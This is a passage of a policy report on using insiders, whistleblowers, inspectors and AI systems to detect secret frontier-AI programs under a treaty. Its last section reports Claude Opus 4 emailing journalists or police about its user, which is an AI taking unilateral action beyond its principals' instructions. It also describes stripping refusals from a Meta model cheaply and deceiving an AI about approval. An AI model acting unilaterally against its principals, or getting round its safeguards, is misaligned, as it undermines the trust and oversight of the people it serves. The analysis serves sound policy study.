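Restrictions on researchers' families may do more to prevent defection than restrictions on the researchers themselves. If officials had stopped Chang's wife from taking their children to Japan, he would have had to choose between staying in Taiwan and leaving his family behind. Travel limits would not stop recruited sources from spying inside their own country, but they make it harder for sources to meet a foreign intelligence officer somewhere safe.

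The restrictions could also make some staff more likely to talk. Bloomberg's report suggests that ambitious engineers may have to choose between staying in China and going abroad earlier in their careers. Those who go early would take few secrets with them, but some of those who stay may resent being trapped. China has not published the number of people on the list, and there seem to be no figures on how many have tried to get around it, so it's hard to tell how much the restrictions reduce the disclosure rate.

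The list would also help hide a secret program. If China already restricts AI researchers for ordinary commercial and security reasons, a foreign agency that learned of new restrictions on another 300 people might not be suspicious.

### Noticing who has gone quiet

In early 1942, Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, looked through foreign journals for responses to a discovery he had made about uranium fission and found none. The leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission, and he concluded that their government had made the subject secret because it wanted a bomb. He wrote to Stalin that April to urge a Soviet program.

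Flyorov was right, and he worked it out without an insider. American physicists had agreed in 1940 to hold back their papers on fission, and he noticed that the papers had stopped appearing. It's hard to say how much his letter mattered, because Soviet spies in Britain had already reported on bomb research there. Under the definitions used here, he had only a strong suspicion, since he could not tell from the missing papers where the work was being done or how far it had got.

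The inference was possible because few people could do this research and Flyorov knew who they were. Frontier AI researchers are also few enough to track. Scher estimates that thousands to tens of thousands of people are capable of the work, and an intelligence agency could keep a file on each one, starting with the companies' contributor lists. The IAEA already collects and analyzes scientific papers to check on nuclear programs, and Scher thinks the same practice would suit AI.

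Suppose a country has 2,000 frontier researchers, and 100 of them drop out of public view each year for ordinary reasons, such as retiring or joining an unannounced startup. If a secret program takes another 270, outsiders will see 370 people disappear, 73% of them into the program. A foreign intelligence service that picked five of the 370 at random would almost certainly pick at least one insider.

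If the program takes only 24 people, 124 will vanish instead of the usual 100. Outsiders might dismiss the increase as a normal fluctuation. If they did investigate, 19% of the missing people would be in the program, and a random pick of five would include at least one insider 66% of the time. A foreign intelligence service would still have to persuade that person to talk. A well-known research community therefore helps foreign services find potential sources more than it makes anyone willing to become one.

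Silence is less revealing in AI than it was in fission physics. Some leading AI companies already publish little about their methods, so a researcher who stops publishing may just have changed employer. A treaty that banned frontier research would make silence even less revealing, because thousands of law-abiding researchers would have to stop publishing on it at the same time. Outsiders would then have to find out where each person had gone to work. A state could prepare for such checks by giving its secret team cover jobs and putting their names on a few harmless papers, which AI systems could help write.

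### Which way the rate moves

| Factor | Likely effect on the disclosure rate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of AI | Raises it, except among people who fear a rival more | Letters, resignations and interviews, mostly from people who could freely quit |
| Habits of publishing and gossip | Raises the rate of careless leaks | Anecdotes |
| Jobs and friends abroad | Raises it where people can leave | Figures on pay and origins, but none on disclosure |
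| Vetting for loyalty | Lowers it if the vetting works | Known failures, but no success rate |
| Surveillance | Lowers it, especially for recruited sources | Expert opinion |
| Severe penalties | Lowers it | Fear of retaliation in at least 43% of Beri and Baker's cases |
| Travel limits | Lowers the rate of defection but may cause resentment | Confirmed rules and press reports, but no data on their effects |
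| Resemblance to legal work | Lowers it until staff learn the truth | None |
| Well-known researchers | Makes recruitment easier | Flyorov's inference, which identified no sources |

Past nuclear and biological weapons programs give a rough sense of how much controls on staff can matter. People at Los Alamos began spying at seven to 14 times the rate estimated for witting insiders in Iraq and Biopreparat, though that estimate rests on a guess about how many people knew. All of them were working on weapons of mass destruction, so the difference probably has more to do with whom the state hired and how tightly it controlled them than with the technology.

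Fear of AI would cancel out a difference of that size only if it made researchers roughly ten times as likely to talk as weapons scientists were. This is possible, but the people who have spoken up so far had little reason to fear prison. AI staff probably would talk at a rate closer to Iraq's than to Los Alamos's in a country that restricts travel and punishes leaks harshly. They could well talk more than the Los Alamos scientists did if they worked in a country with a free press and open borders.

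## Ways to bring insiders' knowledge to inspectors, and how to check it

An insider who wants to expose a secret AI program needs a safe way to reach outsiders, and the outsiders need a way to check whether the story is true. Vanunu had to rely on a freelance journalist to reach outsiders and on a newspaper to check his story. A treaty could set up a safe channel and a way to check claims in advance. But it is easiest to make a state give inspectors access to people it has already declared, and a secret program would try to keep its staff undeclared.

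### Regular meetings with inspectors

Baker and colleagues propose that AI staff meet inspectors in person on a regular schedule. Encrypted messages are not safe enough, because the state may be filming the sender or may have tampered with their computer. The inspectorate would therefore run an office near the workplace and guard the building. The state would have to send relevant employees there from time to time, and every visit would last equally long, so neither a visit nor its length would reveal who was an informant.

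During a visit, an employee could check what the employer has told the inspectors. The employer would load its claims, such as its training code and how it divides computing power among projects, onto a computer. Representatives of both sides would supervise from where neither could see the screen. The inspectors would take a cryptographic hash of the files, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters them, so that the employer could not show one set of claims to its staff and another to the inspectors. An engineer who noticed that a training run was missing could then tell an inspector in private.

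These meetings would take little of inspectors' time if the workforce were small. If 300 people each came for 20 minutes four times a year, the total would be 400 hours, about a fifth of one inspector's working year. The meetings would be much less practical for a chip manufacturer with 100,000 employees. Baker and colleagues suggest inviting mainly the most relevant staff of such companies and leaving the others to report through anonymous internet channels.

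Identical visits conceal who talked, but the content of a report can still identify them. If it includes a figure that only five people knew, the state has five suspects instead of 300. Chang had this problem once his information became specific enough to trace. Inspectors could protect a source by confirming the fact another way before they act on it, but this takes time.

All of this requires a great deal of cooperation from the state, which must allow the office, send its staff and identify them honestly. Inspectors could look for impostors by comparing names with publications and social media, asking questions that someone in the job should be able to answer, and checking whether the number of staff is normal for the work. Using impostors is also risky for the state. If 40 engineers move to a secret site and the state sends 40 other people to their meetings, 40 more people know that something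 is wrong, and each of them regularly sits alone with an inspector.

The state would be safer saying that the 40 engineers had resigned. If the secret site is separate from any declared company, its staff need never appear on a list, and the meetings would produce only rumors from former colleagues. The method is much stronger when the forbidden run takes place in a declared data center, because the people who manage the chips there would have to attend the meetings.

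### Interviews within an agreed scope

Staff may accidentally reveal a violation in an interview, for instance when two engineers describe the same month's work differently. To protect trade and military secrets, Baker and colleagues would limit questions to a narrow range that both sides had agreed on. The state would have to produce the people inspectors asked for and let them answer freely.

The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a precedent. As Scher notes, it gives inspectors the right to interview a facility's staff. It also lets representatives of the inspected state sit in and object to questions they consider irrelevant. Scher similarly suggests that a researcher's own government might oversee the interview to guard against misconduct. This could protect researchers from foreign agencies that want to recruit them, but few people would admit to a violation in front of the government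 that ordered it.

Interviews work better if the inspectors choose whom to see. Take the earlier example of a country with 2,000 frontier researchers, 270 of whom work on a secret program. If inspectors pick 20 of the 2,000 at random, the chance that they meet at least one insider is

1 − (1 − 270 ÷ 2,000)^20 ≈ 95%.

For a team of 24, the chance that inspectors interview at least one insider is only 21%. An interviewed insider might also reveal nothing. If each has a 10% chance of giving the program away by mistake, the chance of exposure falls to 24% for the larger team and 2% for the smaller one. A state could withhold insiders by claiming they were ill or had emigrated. That might work for two or three people, but it would look suspicious for 50.

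Scher would fund research into better lie detectors and thinks that even an unreliable signal could justify a closer look. Baker and colleagues recommend against developing them because governments could abuse them. An imperfect test would also flag many innocent people. If it caught 80% of liars and wrongly flagged 10% of honest people, testing 2,000 researchers, 24 of them insiders, would flag about 19 insiders and 198 innocent people.

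### Iraqi scientists and the inspectors, 2002–03

In November 2002, UN Security Council Resolution 1441 gave inspectors in Iraq unusually strong rights to interview people. They could see anyone they wanted in private, without Iraqi observers, at a place they chose. They could also take interviewees and their families out of the country.

Iraq also had to say who had worked on its weapons programs. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, told the Security Council in January 2003 that Iraq had supplied about 400 names. Earlier inspectors had interviewed or identified more than 3,500 people. Blix could tell that the list was incomplete only because inspectors had been collecting names since 1991. Inspectors under an AI treaty would need a similar list from before the treaty, and AI companies' published contributor lists would be a good start.

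By late January, Blix's team had asked 11 people for private interviews. All insisted on bringing an Iraqi official or on meeting at the government office that dealt with the inspectors. Blix thought they might want proof that they had said nothing to displease the authorities. Iraq promised to encourage people to accept, and by 7 March, 10 of the 38 asked had agreed, seven of them in the previous week. The American-led invasion began on 20 March, before the inspectors had interviewed anyone abroad.

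Iraq turned out to have no banned weapons, though many people outside the country had taken the refusals as a sign of guilt. A scientist with nothing to reveal still had reason to be afraid, because the government could punish him for what it imagined he had said. An employee's refusal to talk is therefore much weaker evidence of a violation than a state's refusal to open a building, and a treaty that presumes a violation from a refusal should treat the two differently. The scheduled meetings that Baker and colleagues propose would help, since nobody would have to volunteer for one.

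### National intelligence work

Intelligence agencies don't need a state's permission to look for people it has hidden. Baker and colleagues would leave this work to national agencies, which have decades of experience, because an international inspectorate with permission to spy would expose its members to new risks. The UN inspectorate in Iraq shows why states might object. In early 1999, newspapers reported that American intelligence had used its inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's government, and the inspectorate never recovered its reputation for independence. If national agencies did this work, countries without strong intelligence services would have to trust the United States and China to watch each other.

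Scher suggests that agencies look for chip rentals and hiring in financial records, intercept communications, and talk to researchers and people close to them. They could also run sting operations, for example by inviting researchers to join a fake secret project and seeing who accepts. Arms treaties between Washington and Moscow, from SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010, barred each side from interfering with the other's "national technical means" of verification, which are satellites and other remote sensors. That ban doesn't protect human sources, whom a state remains free to arrest.

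Hiding a program's staff makes them harder for an intelligence agency to recruit, but impostors are the more serious problem. A state can send a double agent who describes a harmless project, much as South Africa claims to have fed false information to a Polish spy.

Good human intelligence doesn't help if nobody believes it. According to the journalist James Risen, the CIA sent about 30 relatives of Iraqi weapons scientists to question them before the 2003 war. One was a doctor from Cleveland, whose brother had worked on the nuclear program and told her it had been dead since 1991. All the relatives came back with similar answers, but the CIA gave them little weight. Any of the scientists could have been lying, but about 30 denials from separate families deserved more attention.

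### Rewards, asylum and anonymity

Scher informally ranks eight ways to find covert projects by cost and benefit, and puts whistleblowers first. Like Beri and Baker, he takes the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, as a model for rewards. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010.

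Such rewards could be very large in cases of smuggled AI chips. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, so 5,000 of them would cost about $156 million. US export officials can impose a fine of up to twice the value of a transaction, here $312 million, and a reward of 10–30% of that would be $31 million to $94 million. But the reward depends on someone paying the fine, which a government that runs a secret program would not do. A treaty organization would therefore need its own fund and a fixed scale of rewards.

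Money may do little for an engineer who expects to go to prison. Scher therefore suggests guaranteeing asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Beri and Baker propose S visas, which the United States gives to foreign informants, and witness protection for people who receive death threats. These protections help only if the family can leave the country, and travel limits like China's could prevent that.

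Beri and Baker would let people report anonymously through a lawyer or an online platform. Only 13% of the well-known whistleblowers they studied sought anonymity, but a person who stays anonymous is less likely to become well known. Anonymity also makes a report harder to check, because inspectors may never learn whether the person had the job they claimed. Inspectors need a way to send questions back.

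A government can also make its staff feel obliged to report. Scher wants leaders to declare publicly that secret AI development is a serious offense even when a superior orders it. He cites a 1973 directive in which the CIA's director, James Schlesinger, ordered employees to report any activities outside the agency's charter. They responded with almost 700 pages of material, including accounts of illegal surveillance. A leader who had approved a secret program might make such a declaration insincerely, but an insider could still use it to justify reporting. Scher also proposes that AI organizations regularly submit statements, signed by five or more employees in different divisions, that no banned research is going on. Some people who would keep quiet about a violation may be unwilling to sign a false statement.

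### The law in late 2026, and how far it reaches

In the United States, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would apply the SEC's model to illegal chip exports. The summary by its sponsor, Senator Mike Rounds, *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, describes a secure reporting website, protection from retaliation, and rewards of 10–30% of the fines collected. Officials would have to open a formal investigation within 60 days of receiving a credible report. Foreigners could also claim the rewards, according to the *Issue Brief* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank.

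The Senate passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act on 20 May, according to the official record (U.S. Congress, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, 2026). A House committee had approved a similar bill by 43 votes to 1 in April, according to the legislation tracker wtfvote.us (*Stop Stealing our Chips Act*). The Senate's bill was still waiting in the House in June (whistleblower.law, *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap*, 2026). In July, Congress moved to add three other export control measures aimed at China to the annual defense bill (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). The whistleblower bill doesn't seem to have been one of them, and there is no sign that it had become law by late 2026.

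The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, also seems not to have become law. It would bar AI companies from punishing staff who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law or serious dangers to the public, but it offers no rewards for reporting. The protection for reporting public dangers would cover many of the risks in the *Right to Warn* letter that were not yet illegal.

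Neither bill would do much for an engineer inside a foreign government's secret program. American law can't stop a foreign state from firing or imprisoning its own staff. IAPS concedes that US officials find it hard to collect fines even from companies without an American presence, which leaves potential informants with little to gain. A whistleblower law in the violator's own country would be no better if the same government enforces it and runs the program.

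A whistleblower's report can help inspectors even if it isn't enough to expose the program by itself. Scher and colleagues propose finding AI chips by combining whistleblowers' reports with sales records, power monitoring, intelligence and short-notice inspections. An insider at a chip dealer could start such a search without knowing what the chips were for. In March 2025, Singapore arrested three people over $390 million worth of AI servers after an anonymous tip. At the price Scher and colleagues use, that much money would buy about 12,000 H100s, more than twice as many as the 5,000-chip site needs.

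This is a good reply for a state that has to smuggle its chips, since many large server makers and distributors have offices in the United States and could pay a fine. It is much weaker for China, which makes its own AI chips and could set some aside before a treaty took effect. The people who know about those chips would be Chinese officials and employees, who would be hard to reach with American rewards. For them, the treaty would have to provide meetings, interviews and a right to inspect any site they named.

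### Curveball's mobile laboratories

In 1999, an Iraqi chemical engineer named Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi arrived in Germany and asked for asylum. He told German intelligence officers that he had helped Iraq build laboratories on trucks to make biological weapons. The Americans knew him by the code name Curveball. The Germans sent them about 100 reports but refused to let them question him. One American official met him briefly in 2000 and came away with doubts.

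The US intelligence estimate of October 2002 nevertheless stated that Iraq had mobile biological weapons facilities. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, described them to the Security Council in February 2003, citing an eyewitness and three other sources. A presidential commission later found that almost all the information had come from Curveball. One of the other sources was a defector whom the Defense Intelligence Agency had already identified as a fabricator.

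There were good reasons to doubt Curveball. He had described trucks driving in and out of a building at Djerf al Nadaf, but satellite pictures showed a wall in the way. American analysts assumed Iraq had put it up to deceive them. UN inspectors visited the site in February 2003 and found that the wall was real. After the invasion, investigators learned that Curveball had been out of the job since 1995, about when he claimed the work on the trucks began. The CIA withdrew his reports in 2004, and in 2011 he told the *Guardian* that he had made up the story to help bring down Saddam.

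Curveball was convincing for some of the same reasons as Vanunu. He had the right training, knew a real site and gave a lot of technical detail. But Vanunu also brought photographs, answered weapons experts' questions in person, and had worked with people who could recognize him. The Americans who relied on Curveball had none of these ways to check his account. Curveball also had a reason to exaggerate, because an applicant with valuable information is more likely to get asylum, and Scher's proposed guarantee would give every false informant the same reason.

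### How much one report is worth

A report is worth less where false reports are common. Let p be the chance, before any report arrives, that a state has a secret program. Let a be the chance of receiving an insider's report if the program exists, and b the chance of receiving one if it does not. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that the program exists, given the report, is

p × a ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × b).

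Suppose p is 10% and a is 30%. The table shows the result for three values of b. In the last column, inspectors have also confirmed a detail that would hold up 90% of the time if the program existed and 5% of the time if it didn't. Confirming it multiplies the odds by 18.

| Chance of a report if there is no program | Chance that the program exists, after the report | After the detail is confirmed |
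|---|---|---|
| 1% | 77% | 98% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 15% | 18% | 80% |

Confirming a good detail can provide much stronger evidence than a second informant. In the bottom row, a second independent report would raise the chance from 18% to only 31%. If the second informant had merely heard the story from the first, the report wouldn't raise it at all. Powell cited four sources on the mobile laboratories, which sounded like much more evidence than it was.

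Rewards change both a and b. If they doubled a to 60% but raised b from 1% to 5%, the chance that the program exists after a single report would fall from 77% to 57%. The rewards might still be worthwhile because inspectors would hear about twice as many real programs, but inspectors would also have more false leads to investigate. Baker and colleagues would pay only for allegations that someone can confirm independently. According to IAPS, the SEC requires whistleblowers to swear that their information is true and bans people who file frivolous reports.

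These rules wouldn't deter a hostile intelligence service, which could invent a defector to provoke an intrusive inspection of a rival. A state with a secret program could also arrange a few false reports about itself, so that inspectors would find nothing and take the next informant less seriously.

At 40%, inspectors don't have enough evidence to accuse anyone, but they should still follow up. Baker and colleagues suggest that they first request clarification and then investigate the site or staff concerned more closely. If doubts remained, the inspectors could ask for more intrusive access than the treaty normally allows. In an extreme case, they could demand that the state switch off some or all of its AI chips while they investigated, though this would be very expensive if the report was false.

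### What an AI insider could bring

An insider's most useful information is probably the address of a secret site, because inspectors who get there can count the chips themselves without having to trust the informant. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members the right to demand this kind of inspection at short notice, and the inspected country can't refuse, but Scher notes that no country has ever used this right.

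An insider could still supply details that inspectors can check, even without knowing the address or if the government has time to empty the building. Inspectors could look up the chips' serial numbers in the manufacturer's sales records. They could also compare the names of colleagues with a list of researchers who have disappeared from public view, or compare the date of a power failure with grid records.

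Figures from the training run allow the kind of arithmetic that physicists did with Vanunu's flow rates. Suppose an engineer says that 5,000 H100s trained a model the size of the larger DeepSeek-V4, which took about 10^25 operations. With each chip performing 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the run would take

(9.7 × 10^24) ÷ (5,000 × 5 × 10^14 × 86,400) ≈ 45 days.

A five-megawatt site would use about 5,400 megawatt-hours in that time. If the engineer says the run took a week, something is wrong. Figures that agree are only modest evidence, because anyone can now ask an AI model to do the sums and produce plausible charts. A match with the power company's meter would be much harder to fake.

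A copy of the trained model would be stronger evidence still. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at half a byte per parameter would take up 1.4 terabytes and fit on a pocket-sized drive. Copying that much data from a guarded network unnoticed would be difficult. If someone managed it, inspectors could run the model and see whether it was more capable than anything the state had declared. The state might reply that it had trained the model before the treaty or that someone else had made it, so inspectors would still need evidence of when and where it was trained.

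Smuggling the model out could also spread the technology that the treaty was meant to contain. Baker and colleagues would exclude digital transfers of models, data and code from protected whistleblowing, except through systems that keep the contents confidential. A hash of the model file might be a reasonable compromise. An engineer could write the hash on paper, and inspectors who later found a file with the same hash would know it was the model the engineer had reported.

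### AI systems that refuse or report

If AI systems do most of the work in a secret program, they might also serve as witnesses in place of some humans. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest designing AI systems to refuse to help violate international agreements. They expected a few years of research to make this feasible for 2024's systems, but thought it might be extremely difficult for much more capable ones. Baker and colleagues go further, suggesting that a treaty could require developers to train automated engineers to report violations too.

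Some AI models already do something like this without a treaty. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025, giving it access to email and telling it to act boldly, the model sometimes emailed journalists or the police about serious wrongdoing by its user. A secret data center would probably have no outside connection, so a model there could refuse to work but could report wrongdoing only to the staff.

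The state could train the behavior out, but Baker and colleagues point out that people would have to do this, or decide to leave the behavior out from the start, and those people could become whistleblowers. There might be very few of them, though. In 2023, Simon Lermen and two colleagues removed most of the refusals from a 70-billion-parameter Meta model with a single chip and less than $200. If a program with 300 witting insiders needed five more people to do this, the expected number of disclosures would rise by less than 2%. It might not rise at all if the core team did the work itself.

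The state might not even need to retrain the system. It could tell the AI that inspectors had approved the run, just as it could tell its engineers, and an AI that sees only code and test results would have no way to check the claim.

False alarms would be a problem at law-abiding companies. If AI systems carried out ten million tasks a day and wrongly reported one in a million, inspectors would receive ten false reports every day. Users could cause more by faking violations. Agreement among many copies of a model would not help much, because they would tend to make the same mistake.

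The proposal makes more sense for declared data centers. Inspectors there could compare each AI system's hash with the hash of a version both governments had approved, and give the system a secure way to report to them. A state that wanted to use those chips for a forbidden run would have to replace the approved system without the inspectors noticing, or do the work without its help.
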